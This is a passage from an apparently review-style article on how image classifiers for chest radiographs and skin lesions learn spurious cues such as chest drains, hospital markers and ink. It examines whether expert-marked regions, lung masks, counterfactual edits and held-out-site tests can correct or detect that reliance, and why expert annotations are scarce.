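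The benefit of expert marks persisted for enlarged hearts, where AUC on the reversed test images was 0.64 with ordinary training, 0.69 with ActDiff, 0.74 with GradMask and 0.78 with masked training. Most of the benefit disappeared for pneumonia, where AUC was 0.37 with ordinary training, 0.33 with ActDiff and 0.43 with masked training, all worse than guessing. The ordinary network's AUC on the validation images was 0.92, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from those images.

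Changes in the attribution maps did not reliably predict these results. In the hospital task, ActDiff raised the overlap between one kind of map and the mask from 0.33 to 0.58 (1 is perfect), but improved the AUC by only 0.03. Masked training raised the overlap only to 0.38 but improved the AUC by 0.07. In the reversed beam task, ActDiff's overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02 while its AUC more than tripled. Overlap and AUC did rise together in a synthetic task, where the networks counted crosses and a square in the corner indicated the correct answer.

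The study's design limits what it can show about expert marks at new hospitals. The hospital task hid the edges of every radiograph with the same circular mask. This mask needed no radiologist, so the best correction in that task is weak evidence about the value of expert annotations. The pneumonia boxes were real annotations, but all those images came from one collection.

Reversing a link also differs from moving to a new hospital. PadChest and NIH both supplied training images, so no site was held out, and the networks had already been exposed to each hospital's equipment and patients. The test measures how strongly the networks depended on the hospital, under harsher conditions than most real hospitals would present, but it can't measure how well they would perform on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

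### Keeping only the lungs

COVID-19 researchers often tried a simpler mask, an outline of the lungs, which excludes text and markers outside the chest but doesn't locate the disease.

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, collected 2,678 radiographs from eight sources. They trained one network to outline the lungs, using 1,483 images in which the lungs had already been outlined, some by the researchers themselves. They then blacked out everything outside the lungs, cropped the images and trained three kinds of classifier to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs.

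When classifiers saw only the lungs instead of the full image, the best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83. The score for other pneumonia fell from 0.91 to 0.89, and the score for normal lungs did not change. Attribution maps from the full-image classifiers often highlighted writing on the radiographs. The researchers suggest that one cue the classifiers used was the phrase "AP Portable", which appears on images from the portable machines used for very ill patients. They regard the lower, lung-only scores as more realistic.

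That interpretation is plausible, but removing real evidence would also lower the score. For example, the automatic outlines left out the area where the lung overlaps the heart. Deciding between the two explanations requires testing both kinds of classifier at a new site.

The masks also left much of the information that identifies an image's source. When Teixeira and colleagues trained networks to identify which collection an image came from, one network's average F1 score for the two largest collections fell from 0.93 on full images to 0.78 on lungs alone. Differences in contrast or processing affect the lungs too, so masking the rest of the image does not remove them.

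In the study's partial external test, the researchers trained classifiers on COVID-19 images from one collection and tested them on those from two others, then swapped the roles. The best average F1 score was 0.74, and the AUC was 0.9. But they ran this test only on lung images, so it can't show whether the masks helped.

Most of the comparison images in both halves also came from the RSNA pneumonia set, which contained no COVID-19. When the classifier was tested on the smaller half, 1,000 of the 1,019 images without COVID-19 came from RSNA. A network that recognised only the RSNA images would have had an AUC of about 0.99 on that half and about 0.93 on the larger one. Since networks could still identify RSNA images from the lungs alone, an AUC of 0.9 is weak evidence that the classifiers had learned to detect COVID-19. The researchers acknowledge that the shared source leaves some bias.

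In *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) used explanation-based learning instead of removing the background in advance. In this method, feedback on a model's explanations guides further training. Their COVID-19 radiographs also came from several sources, and they warn that combining sources can introduce unintended cues. Such a collection is suitable for finding these cues, but testing on more images from the same sources can't show whether the feedback would help at another hospital.

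### Recent work with radiologists' regions

Newer methods still use marked regions, often for problems with few training images. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (Wang, Uddin and Santosh, 2026) describes one such method, Doctor-in-the-Loop, from Caragliano and colleagues. It uses regions that radiologists marked on CT scans to guide a network for non-small cell lung cancer. CT produces cross-sections of the chest, so even an external test of this method would not show how an X-ray model performs at a new hospital.

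Outside chest imaging, Rizhko, Erdman and colleagues (2024) used segmentation masks to guide a network's attention when diagnosing hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. In *Improving Identically Distributed and Out-of-Distribution Medical Image Classification with Segmentation-Guided Attention*, they report significantly better accuracy. They tested the network on data that differed from the training data as well as data that resembled it, so the result is more relevant to transfer than a purely internal test. Still, the kidney is a single organ in a fairly predictable place, and a mask may be more useful there than for a faint finding somewhere in the lungs.

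Wang and colleagues tested their method on chest radiographs and brain scans. Their networks sort images into three classes using one, three or five labelled examples of each. A network averages its internal description of the examples in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. During training, an explanation penalty grows when the Grad-CAM map does not overlap the region a radiologist marked.

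The radiographs came from two collections: VinDr-CXR, with three kinds of lung abnormality, and SIIM-COVID, with three categories of COVID-19-related appearance. Random guessing would be about 33% accurate if the classes were balanced.

| Examples per class | VinDr-CXR, no regions | VinDr-CXR, with regions | SIIM-COVID, no regions | SIIM-COVID, with regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 41.8% | 40.8% | 39.4% |
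| 3 | 54.3% | 56.5% | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 76.1% | 51.0% | 62.1% |

The regions made a large difference only with five examples per class. With one or three, they slightly lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points but AUC fell from 0.647 to 0.608. On the brain scans, the regions helped in all three settings, by 2.8 to 4.6 points.

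The size of the effect on radiographs is uncertain because Wang and colleagues report conflicting figures. In a separate experiment to choose the penalty strength, the guided network reached 73.3% on VinDr-CXR with three examples per class, but the best accuracy for that setting in the main results is 56.5%. For SIIM-COVID, the figures are 55.8% in the separate experiment and 43.0% in the main results. If the higher figures are right, the expert-marked regions may help with fewer examples than the main results suggest. Either way, the paper compares guided and unguided X-ray networks within each collection, rather than training on one hospital's images and testing on another's.

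## Which cues can a marked region not remove?

A marked region works best on a cue confined to one place away from the disease. It works less well on a cue that overlaps the disease, and worst on one that affects the whole image, because that cue is also present inside whatever region the clinician keeps. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) makes a similar distinction between local cues, such as a hospital's marks on X-rays, and global ones, such as the patient's position, the type of machine and the size of the image. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) separates visible objects, such as chest tubes, ink and rulers, from the "style" that a hospital's scanners and protocols give its images. Neither paper has a separate category for objects that overlap the disease.

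### Cues outside the lesion

If a photograph shows a mole with a green patch stuck to the skin beside it, a clinician can outline the patch or the mole. Either outline lets developers exclude the patch and keep the mole.

Marking a region removes only the marked object, even when that object is easy to outline. Nauta's retrained network had seen almost no patches in training, but it still missed about half of the cancers that had a patch pasted next to them. A clinician can outline the metal token in the corner of a radiograph, but Zech's network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

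### Cues that overlap the lesion

An outline of a melanoma includes any dark hair lying across it. Tracing the hair separately lets developers penalise a model for using those pixels, but the penalty also covers the strip of lesion under the hair. A program that fills in the strip has to invent that part of the melanoma, and could erase a real streak or add a false one. Ink that runs over the edge of a lesion causes the same problem.

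A chest drain is a mixed case, because most of the tube may lie outside the collapsed area while its tip lies inside. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, measured how much outlines of the collapsed area reduced reliance on drains. Their 3,062 test images came from one German hospital, where 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung on one side had a drain, compared with 13% of those without a collapsed lung. They compared two versions of a network that learns from both labels and outlines:

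| Collapsed lungs outlined in training | AUC, patients without a drain | AUC, patients with a drain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.601 | 0.767 | 0.166 |
| 100% | 0.831 | 0.892 | 0.061 |

The gap shrank by almost two-thirds but did not close. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because the second version also trained on images from several more clinics, including a few from the test hospital. The remaining gap was clearest for collapses less than 1 cm wide. Rueckel and colleagues suggest that these were too rare in training, because the team had to leave out any collapse too small to outline.

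### Cues spread over the whole image

A marked region cannot remove a cue that affects the whole image. For example, a portable X-ray machine might produce images with lower contrast than the machine in the radiology department. The lower contrast is present in the lungs as well as the corners, so outlining the lungs does not remove it, and marking it as irrelevant would mean marking every pixel. Similarly, a yellow cast over a skin photograph colours the lesion too. In the CDEP experiment on digits, penalising single pixels partly corrected a colour cue, but colour is a real sign in a melanoma, and the same penalty could remove that sign.

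The patient's position is even harder to remove by marking regions. If sicker patients lie down for their X-rays, a clinician could mark the raised shoulders as irrelevant, but the direction of the beam also changes how the heart and any fluid around the lungs look, so the model could still pick up the position from areas that matter for the diagnosis.

People may not even see such a cue. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) imitated subtle camera lens distortions by adding faint noise to everyday photographs, with a different pattern for each class. The patterns were hard to see, but a network could learn them.

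It is hard to tell how much real networks depend on cues of this kind. On CheXpert radiographs, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* found signs of cue use scattered over many regions. But the diagnosis in that test was fluid around the lungs, which does not always appear in the same place, and this could also explain the scatter. Teixeira and colleagues found that networks could identify an image's source from the lungs alone, but they caution that the networks may partly have recognised the disease, because most of the COVID-19 images came from one collection and most of the normal images from another.

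For a cue with no location, developers can use a label that says which images have it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested two such approaches, including on CheXpert images in which the patient's sex predicted fluid around the lungs. The first repeats images with rare combinations of cue and diagnosis until the link weakens. The second splits the network's internal description of an image into z₁, which predicts the disease, and z₂, which predicts the cue, and penalises any statistical dependence between them:

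total loss = L_pred + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

L_pred here is the average of the prediction errors for the disease and the cue, and D is zero when the two parts are independent. The best networks used both approaches.

### A controlled comparison

Dembinsky and colleagues compared three kinds of cue. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. The cue was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. It matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test it matched 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

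The researchers knew exactly which pixels belonged to the garment, so every mask was correct. They used the masks either to edit the training images or to constrain the attribution map.

Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for constraining the attribution map, although the constraints moved up to 14 points more of the attribution onto the garment. Garment-only training did not help much unless the background strongly predicted the class. None of the methods made a noteworthy difference when there was no cue to correct.

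The researchers also compared the networks' accuracy on pictures that contained only the garment with their accuracy on pictures that contained only the cue. If a network scored 70% on garments and 40% on cues, the difference would be 30 points in favor of the garment. Training on the garment alone shifted this difference most reliably, again for squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. This shift is better evidence than accuracy alone that the networks had changed what they used.

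These non-medical images have artificial cues and sharp-edged objects, and no cue crosses the object in one place as a hair or a drain does. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to what a hospital should expect. In medical images too, cutting away the background cannot remove a cue that is also in the foreground. A map can also improve much more than the network's behaviour, a mismatch Viviano's team had already found in medical images.

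### Can heatmaps show that a correction worked?

Heatmaps are a poor way to check a corrected network, especially if the correction acted on the map itself. Dembinsky and colleagues trained with input gradients, and the improvement carried over well to related gradient maps but less to methods that hide parts of the image. Friedrich's team had earlier found that Grad-CAM and LIME gave conflicting results on whether CDEP had reduced the use of patches in skin images.

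Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their methods in one experiment with squares that matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy rose, the network relied more on the garment, and the maps moved onto the garment, but they became worse at identifying the pixels whose removal changed the prediction. The researchers think the maps had moved further towards the garment than the network's behaviour had.

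Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps could warn a doctor about individual mistakes made by a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They trained both on NIH radiographs and tested them on new NIH images and on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Every network made 303,768 decisions, counting each finding on each radiograph separately.

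For each decision, the researchers calculated how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, E is 1.5. An evenly spread map has an E of 1. The researchers then asked whether E helped separate correct decisions from wrong ones when they already knew the network's confidence, which they measured mainly by the score's distance from the threshold.

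Adding E to a detector fitted on NIH images barely helped it tell correct flags from wrong ones. The AUC for flagged findings rose by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011 at any hospital. Confidence alone gave an AUC of 0.61 to 0.69. There were plenty of errors to detect, since between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were wrong.

For the convolutional network, the relationship between map concentration and correctness also reversed between sites. At NIH, among decisions with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were associated with correct decisions, so the detector from NIH weighted E in the wrong direction and its AUC fell by 0.023. Much of the reversal probably came from the sites' different mix of findings, because E was only weakly related to correctness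 within any one finding at either site.

There is a simple reason why a convincing map can accompany a wrong answer. In this convolutional network, the raw output z for a finding is an average over the cells of the last feature maps, plus a constant b. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map M satisfies

Σ M = H · W · (z − b)

where H and W are the map's height and width in cells, leaving out a constant scaling factor. The map shows where the evidence for the score lies, but it is not a second opinion on the score. A false alarm also needs strong evidence, and that evidence is usually in the chest.

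Chapagai and colleagues did not train any network on expert marks, so their results don't show whether such training works. They also measured attention to the whole chest, not to the lesion. A network that relied on chest drains could have a high E, because much of a drain lies inside the chest. After training that penalises attribution outside the chest, nearly every map would have a high E, so E would probably be even less useful as a warning. A hospital should therefore not accept a corrected network just because its heatmaps look right.

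### Changing the cue or the disease

A direct check changes one thing in an image and measures the effect on the classifier's score. Researchers have pasted patches next to melanomas and swapped the metal tokens on radiographs. Drains are harder to edit, because removing one convincingly means redrawing the lung behind it. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead kept the drain and removed the collapsed lung. Its generative model redraws the area inside one mask and leaves a second masked area unchanged. Without the second mask, an editing program may remove the drain too, because it has learned to associate drains with collapsed lungs, as the classifier has.

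They edited COVID-19 images in a similar way, removing signs of the disease but keeping traces of the source. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and on the edited images, all of which should be classified as negative.

| Classifier | Ordinary images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, both from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
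| Collapsed lung, trained on labels | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, trained on labels and outlines | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The third classifier called most of the edited images positive because the drain was still there. The fourth had also learned to outline collapsed lungs and drains, and it did far better. But it trained on a different collection, so the outlines may not explain the whole difference. Both columns matter because a classifier that never reported disease would score 100% on the edited images.

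This check depends on accurate edits. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), readers who did not know which program had made each image accepted 82.1% of RadEdit's edits and 93.3% of a newer editor's. If an edit leaves some disease behind, even a perfect classifier will appear to fail. Pérez-García and colleagues guarded against this by also testing classifiers that should still perform well after the change. The second COVID-19 classifier's score held steady, which suggests that faulty edits did not cause the first one's score to drop sharply.

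In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) trained a program to alter each radiograph until the classifier changed its diagnosis, then used a separate detector to see whether the cue had changed as well. They measured the classifier's reliance on the cue as |d(x) − d(x′)|, where d(x) and d(x′) are the detector's scores for the original and altered images. When the cue was medical devices that predicted fluid around the lungs, reliance was 0.76 for an ordinary classifier and 0.22 for one trained to do well on every combination of device and diagnosis. That training required labels for the devices but no marked regions. The detector for devices had an AUC of only 0.82, so these values are approximate.

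Editing can also test cues that cover the whole image. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained a generative model to redraw a radiograph as if it came from another manufacturer's scanner. The resulting changes in pneumonia classifiers' performance had a correlation of 0.93 with the changes on real images from that scanner, compared with 0.30 for sharpening the image, the best simple alteration.

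That correlation combines two tests, one in which performance fell on the other scanner and one in which it rose, so it partly reflects the method predicting the direction of the change correctly. The agreement in ranking was weaker, at 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Still, a hospital could use this method to compare a network before and after correction. The hospital would need images from the new scanner to train the generative model, but not diagnoses for them.

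### Testing with and without the cue

A hospital does not need to edit images if it has enough real ones for three test sets. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* used one set with the cue on its usual class, one with the cue on the opposite class, and one without the cue. A network that ignores the cue should do about equally well on all three. Testing only on the set without the cue is not enough, which was the weakness of Friedrich's patch-free test.

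Rueckel and colleagues tested how well their models separated patients with a collapsed lung from patients without one, dividing both groups by whether the patient had a drain. The hardest task was separating patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain from those who had a drain but no collapsed lung. The model trained with outlines for only 47% of its collapsed lungs could not tell these two groups apart at all. The model trained with outlines for all of them did significantly better, at least for collapses wider than 1 cm. The groups contain different patients, so a difference in performance between them could also reflect how severe or visible the disease is.

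When the cue is unknown, researchers can hide the disease instead, as Bissoto's team did with skin lesions. *Mask of Truth* hid the lungs in radiographs from PadChest. For all five findings tested, networks trained on full images did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. Networks trained and tested with a box over the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the beam direction.

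Features outside the lungs can be real findings rather than shortcut cues, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the edges of the lungs. A tight cut-out also looks unlike any image the network has seen. The researchers used boxes as well as outlines so that the mask would not reveal the shape of the lungs, and asked a radiology resident to read some of the masked images.

### Testing at a held-out site

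Testing a corrected network at a held-out site shows whether it works there, but the uncorrected network must be tested at the same site to show whether the correction helped. Chapagai and colleagues tested an uncorrected convolutional network, and its average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The researchers attribute the rise to more reliable labels. If the network had been corrected beforehand, readers might have attributed the rise to the correction.

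The strongest design changes the cue at the held-out site, as Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei did when they tested on the same Heidelberg lesions with and without ink. Researchers also need to report errors at the threshold the hospital will use. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs reasonably well (AUC 0.83), but at the threshold chosen on NIH images, its sensitivity for that finding fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

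## Why are expert annotations scarce, and what can replace them?

Radiologists have drawn boxes or outlines on fewer than 1% of the images in two of the largest public collections of chest radiographs. Specialists are expensive and disagree often enough that several usually have to mark the same image, and marks made for one disease rarely help with another. People without medical training can label drains and some other tubes well, and software can outline the lungs, but neither has replaced experts for marking faint signs of disease.

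### How many images have expert marks

A radiologist drew boxes on 880 of the 112,120 radiographs in ChestX-ray14, or 0.8%, according to Luo and colleagues. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *VinDr-CXR*, give 983, possibly because they counted boxes instead of images. CheXpert has 224,316 radiographs, and Chapagai and colleagues list 426 with radiologists' outlines, or 0.2%. These outlines, known as CheXlocalize, cover only validation and test images, so training a network on them would use up the images meant for testing it.

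Some groups have marked far more. Ten radiologists with 4 to 30 years of experience annotated 34,501 radiographs for Luo's team. Two of them read each image, so each radiologist read about 6,900 images on average, not counting the disagreements that a senior colleague settled. If each reading took two minutes, that would be 230 hours per radiologist, or almost six working weeks.

For VinDr-CXR, 17 radiologists annotated 18,000 radiographs from two Vietnamese hospitals. Each of the 15,000 training images was annotated independently by three of them. For the 3,000 test images, two more experienced radiologists then reviewed the first three readers' annotations and agreed on a final version. The project's full annotated set contains 54,485 studies, about three times as many, according to *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022). Part of the public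 shortage therefore exists because some completed annotations have not been published.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) relied on volunteer specialists to annotate NIH radiographs for its pneumonia competition, according to the trade magazine ITN (2018).

Dermatologists' annotations are fewer. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023), 14 dermatologists marked the features that supported the diagnosis in 3,611 images of melanomas and moles. One marked all the images, and the other 13 marked 200 to 300 lesions each. For *DermX* (Jalaboi, Faye and colleagues, 2022), eight dermatologists outlined features of six skin diseases, such as acne and psoriasis, in 554 images. A later description of the collection, in *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks*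 (2023), gives the number of images as 524. For *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), one dermatologist recorded which of 48 features each of 3,886 images showed, but did not mark where.

| Collection | Marked images | Annotators | Type of mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 880 | 1 radiologist | Boxes |
| CheXpert (CheXlocalize) | 426 | Radiologists | Outlines |
| Luo and colleagues | 34,501 | 10 radiologists | Boxes for nine findings |
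| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | 17 radiologists | Boxes for 22 findings |
| Chanda and colleagues | 3,611 | 14 dermatologists | Regions showing features of melanomas and moles |
| DermX | 554 | 8 dermatologists | Outlines of features of six diseases |
| SkinCon | 3,886 | 1 dermatologist | Ticks for 48 features, no locations |

These totals overstate how many marks exist for any one disease. The VinDr-CXR training set took 45,000 readings, but 71% of its radiographs showed no abnormality. By majority vote, 41 showed a broken rib, one a broken collarbone and only 58 a collapsed lung, the disease for which chest drains are the best-known shortcut cue. Saab's team got a large improvement from 300 outlined collapsed lungs, but at the VinDr-CXR rate, finding that many would mean reading about 78,000 radiographs. Searching the written reports first would avoid most of that work.

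### Why so few exist

Marking images takes clinicians away from other work. Jalaboi and colleagues describe a worldwide shortage of dermatologists. Nguyen and colleagues list the expense of physicians' time among the main obstacles to building a dataset, and add that several experts have to read each image to reduce individual bias, which multiplies the cost. They also had to build their own labelling software.

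Routine medical records don't solve the problem because they rarely contain outlines. Radiologists already write a report on each radiograph, and software can extract a diagnosis from it with little extra work, but the result is a label for the whole image, and even that can be poor. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) compared the labels extracted for NIH radiographs with three sets that experts had made by looking at the images. Agreement was moderate at best, and for pneumonia it was slight or absent. The researchers point out that diagnosing pneumonia usually requires information beyond the radiograph.

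Protecting privacy adds more work. Before releasing VinDr-CXR, Nguyen's team removed patients' details from the files and used an algorithm to erase text from the images. Ten people then checked every image by hand. The erased text may include writing that networks could use as a cue, in which case the cleaned images would be less useful for teaching a network to ignore such writing.

Annotations also tend to be useful only for the task they were drawn for. A box around a broken rib does not help to correct a pneumonia classifier. Jalaboi and colleagues note that the lesion outlines in ISIC images show where a lesion is but not why it has a particular diagnosis. For actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, the surrounding skin is as important as the lesion, so a network trained to ignore everything outside the outline would lose diagnostic evidence. For their own outlines, Jalaboi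 and colleagues told dermatologists to include irrelevant areas when separating them would take too long. This is reasonable for explaining a diagnosis, but it could leave a hair or an ink line inside the marked region.

Finally, experts usually mark disease rather than artefacts. Radiologists drew boxes around 22 types of finding for VinDr-CXR, and none is a drain, a tube or a hospital's marker. Researchers could ask experts to mark these objects, but they would first have to suspect that a network uses them. Similarly, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe labelling a sample of images to search for cues as slow, subjective and limited by the labeller's knowledge.

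### How much experts disagree

Agreement between readers is often measured by kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), kappa for dermatologists' diagnoses was 0.456 on skin images that every network in the study had classified correctly. On images that the networks consistently misclassified, it was 0.275, and the dermatologists were right only 29.6% of the time. These figures are for diagnoses, not outlines, but dermatologists who disagree about what a lesion is will probably also disagree about which part of it matters. Expert outlines may therefore be least reliable on the images that networks most often misclassify.

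In a separate part of their study, Chanda and colleagues measured how much clinicians agreed on the reasons for a diagnosis. Clinicians chose features from a list to explain their diagnosis of each lesion, and the researchers scored the overlap between pairs who had seen the same image. The average score was 0.28; two clinicians who each chose two features, one of them in common, would score 0.5. Some of this disagreement came from clinicians who had reached different diagnoses. The dermatologists who marked the training images may have agreed more, because they already knew the diagnosis.

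One dermatologist's habit affected what the network learned. This annotator labeled most moles "melanoma simulators", meaning moles that resemble melanomas. Chanda and colleagues kept every feature that any annotator chose, so "melanoma simulator" became the network's most common explanation for moles. Many clinicians in the study disagreed with it. Adding more annotators under this rule would not have removed the error, but a majority vote might have.

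Agreement on SkinCon is much higher, but the figures may overstate how reliable the labels are. One dermatologist reviewed 10% of the images from the larger of its two sources and accepted 97.6% of the ticked features. That check could not find every feature the first dermatologist had missed, and seeing the existing answers may have influenced the reviewer. When two other dermatologists labelled 956 images independently, they agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. If this counts all 48 features, including those that both readers left blank, chance could explain most of the agreement. The reviewed images averaged only 3.4 ticks each, and two people ticking that many features at random would agree about 87% of the time.

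Radiologists agree fairly well on roughly where a finding is. In a test reported by Chapagai and colleagues, radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, and that point fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time, compared with at most 57.5% for the brightest point on a network's Grad-CAM map. Marking a point also takes less time than drawing an outline, but it doesn't show where the disease ends.

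Researchers can also keep the disagreement in the training data. In DermX, each pixel's value was the share of dermatologists who had included it in their outline. Jalaboi and colleagues kept the ten features that appeared in at least 30 images and on which the dermatologists agreed enough. They trained one network to recognise the features and another to both recognise them and match the outlines. Both networks had an F1 score of 0.79 for diagnosis. Training on the outlines raised the F1 score for recognising features from 0.77 to 0.79 but lowered the score for locating them from 0.39 to 0.35. With only about 500 training images, the experiment may have been too small to show a larger benefit.

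### How many marks are needed, and how accurate must they be?

Friedrich and colleagues tested six correction methods with incomplete and misplaced marks, using their digit and clothing images with misleading squares in the corner. Correct marks covered the square, except for HINT, which rewards attention to the right region and so needed marks on the object. Incomplete marks covered only the top half of the correct region. Misplaced marks were small rectangles near the top or bottom edge that touched neither the square nor the object.

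The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the uncorrected network's accuracy of 58.3% on the clothing images.

| Method | Arbitrary marks | Incomplete marks | Correct marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| HINT | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

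Friedrich and colleagues conclude that incomplete marks are nearly as good as correct ones. That was true for four of the six methods on the digits. On the clothing data, however, incomplete marks gave RRR about three-quarters of the benefit of correct marks, RBR about half and counterexamples only an eighth. HINT worked only with the incomplete marks, which is hard to explain and suggests that its results depend heavily on details of the training.

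Misplaced marks affected the methods very differently. They hardly changed RRR, as one would hope, since they contain no useful information. RBR's accuracy fell to about 21%, and the researchers suspect that training had collapsed. CDEP still got two-thirds of its usual benefit from them, so part of its effect must come from something other than the expert's knowledge. A hospital could check for this by training one network with the real marks and another with the same marks moved to random positions.

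RRR needed only a few dozen correct marks to overcome the cue. The squares in these tests were all the same size and always in a corner, so a few examples represented the rest. Medical images will probably need more marks because rulers and drains vary in shape and position. The researchers left ISIC images out of these tests because they suspected the images contained other cues.

Studies of medical images have used more annotations. Saab's experiment used 300 outlines, and Luo's team got much of the benefit of boxes by using them on a fifth of their training set, or 5,763 radiographs. Luo's team didn't try a smaller share, so the minimum could be lower.

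### Getting more from experts' time

Experts can tick the features an image shows much faster than they can outline them. Daneshjou and colleagues used the ticks in the SkinCon dataset to rebuild the final stage of an existing skin cancer classifier, so that it made its diagnosis from 22 features, such as ulcers and visible blood vessels. They needed only 50 images with each feature and 50 without it. On a separate collection of images, the AUC rose from 0.595 to 0.639. It rose from 0.632 to 0.727 for patients with olive or light brown skin, but only from 0.528 to 0.542 for those with the darkest skin.

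The ticks may not explain the whole gain, because the rebuilt stage also learned from 2,787 more images with diagnoses. It had learned that scars suggest a benign lesion, although skin cancers can return next to a surgical scar. Reducing an image to features with familiar names makes such mistakes easier to notice but doesn't prevent them.

Developers can also combine a small set of marked images with a larger unmarked one. Chanda and colleagues' first classifier learned only from marked images. It put far more of its attribution on the lesion than an ordinary network did, but was about as accurate (81% versus 80%). *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that this classifier did not generalise well enough because it depended on annotated data. The researchers changed the loss so that all images contributed an error for the diagnosis, and marked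 images also contributed errors for the features and the attribution map. The classifier then generalised better, probably because it could learn from many more images.

Another approach is to choose which images the experts mark. Wang and colleagues give each candidate image a score:

score = λ · H + (1 − λ) · D

H measures how uncertain the network is about the diagnosis, and D measures how poorly its Grad-CAM map overlaps the region the expert marked. H alone could miss images on which the network confidently relies on a drain, but D could still select them if the map highlights the drain instead of the disease.

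Wang and colleagues started with 200 random images and added the 120 with the highest scores in each of four rounds, for a total of 680. Using networks that compare each new image with five examples per class, they got 52.4% accuracy on VinDr-CXR, compared with 45.5% when they chose the same number of images at random. On the COVID-19 radiographs, accuracy was 52.7% with the selected images and 38.3% with random ones. With one or three examples per class on VinDr-CXR, the selected images gave lower accuracy than the random ones.

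However, the method saves no expert time in the form the researchers tested, because calculating D requires an expert-marked region for every candidate, including those the method rejects. They describe it as a way to choose from collections that experts have already marked. A hospital with unmarked images could use H, but would need a substitute for D, such as a rough outline made by software.

### Marks by people without medical training

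Non-experts can help most by labelling objects that experts seldom mark. For the NEATX dataset, two of Cheplygina's colleagues with a background in data science studied guides to tubes in radiographs. They then labelled chest drains in 3,709 NIH images of collapsed lungs and four kinds of tube in 1,011 PadChest images. Each worked alone and recorded how certain they were. They kept the 3,543 NIH images on which both were certain.

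A radiologist had already labelled drains in other NIH images, so Cheplygina and colleagues compared the two sources indirectly, by training a drain detector on the non-experts' labels and testing it against both. Its AUC was 0.921 on new images labelled by the non-experts and 0.896 on radiologist-labelled images that the non-experts had not used for practice. The small difference suggests that the non-experts had learned to identify drains roughly as the radiologist did.

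For PadChest, agreement between the non-experts' labels and the collection's own varied by type of tube. Kappa was 0.91 for breathing tubes inserted through the neck and 0.72 for chest drains, but lower for feeding tubes through the nose and breathing tubes through the mouth. Some of the disagreements may be errors in PadChest's tube labels, because software had extracted about 90% of those labels from written reports.

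The NEATX annotators put considerable effort into learning the task, and Cheplygina and colleagues warn that paid crowd workers might do worse. They also advise against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm outperforms another. Such labels could help train a corrected network, but showing that the correction worked would still require reliable labels and expert involvement.

NEATX labels record whether a drain is present but not where it is, so they can't supply the region that RRR or CDEP needs. They suit methods that unlearn a cue, such as those Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used for rulers, and can be used to divide test patients into those with and without drains. Presence labels may be enough for many corrections of visible objects.

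### Labels and regions from software

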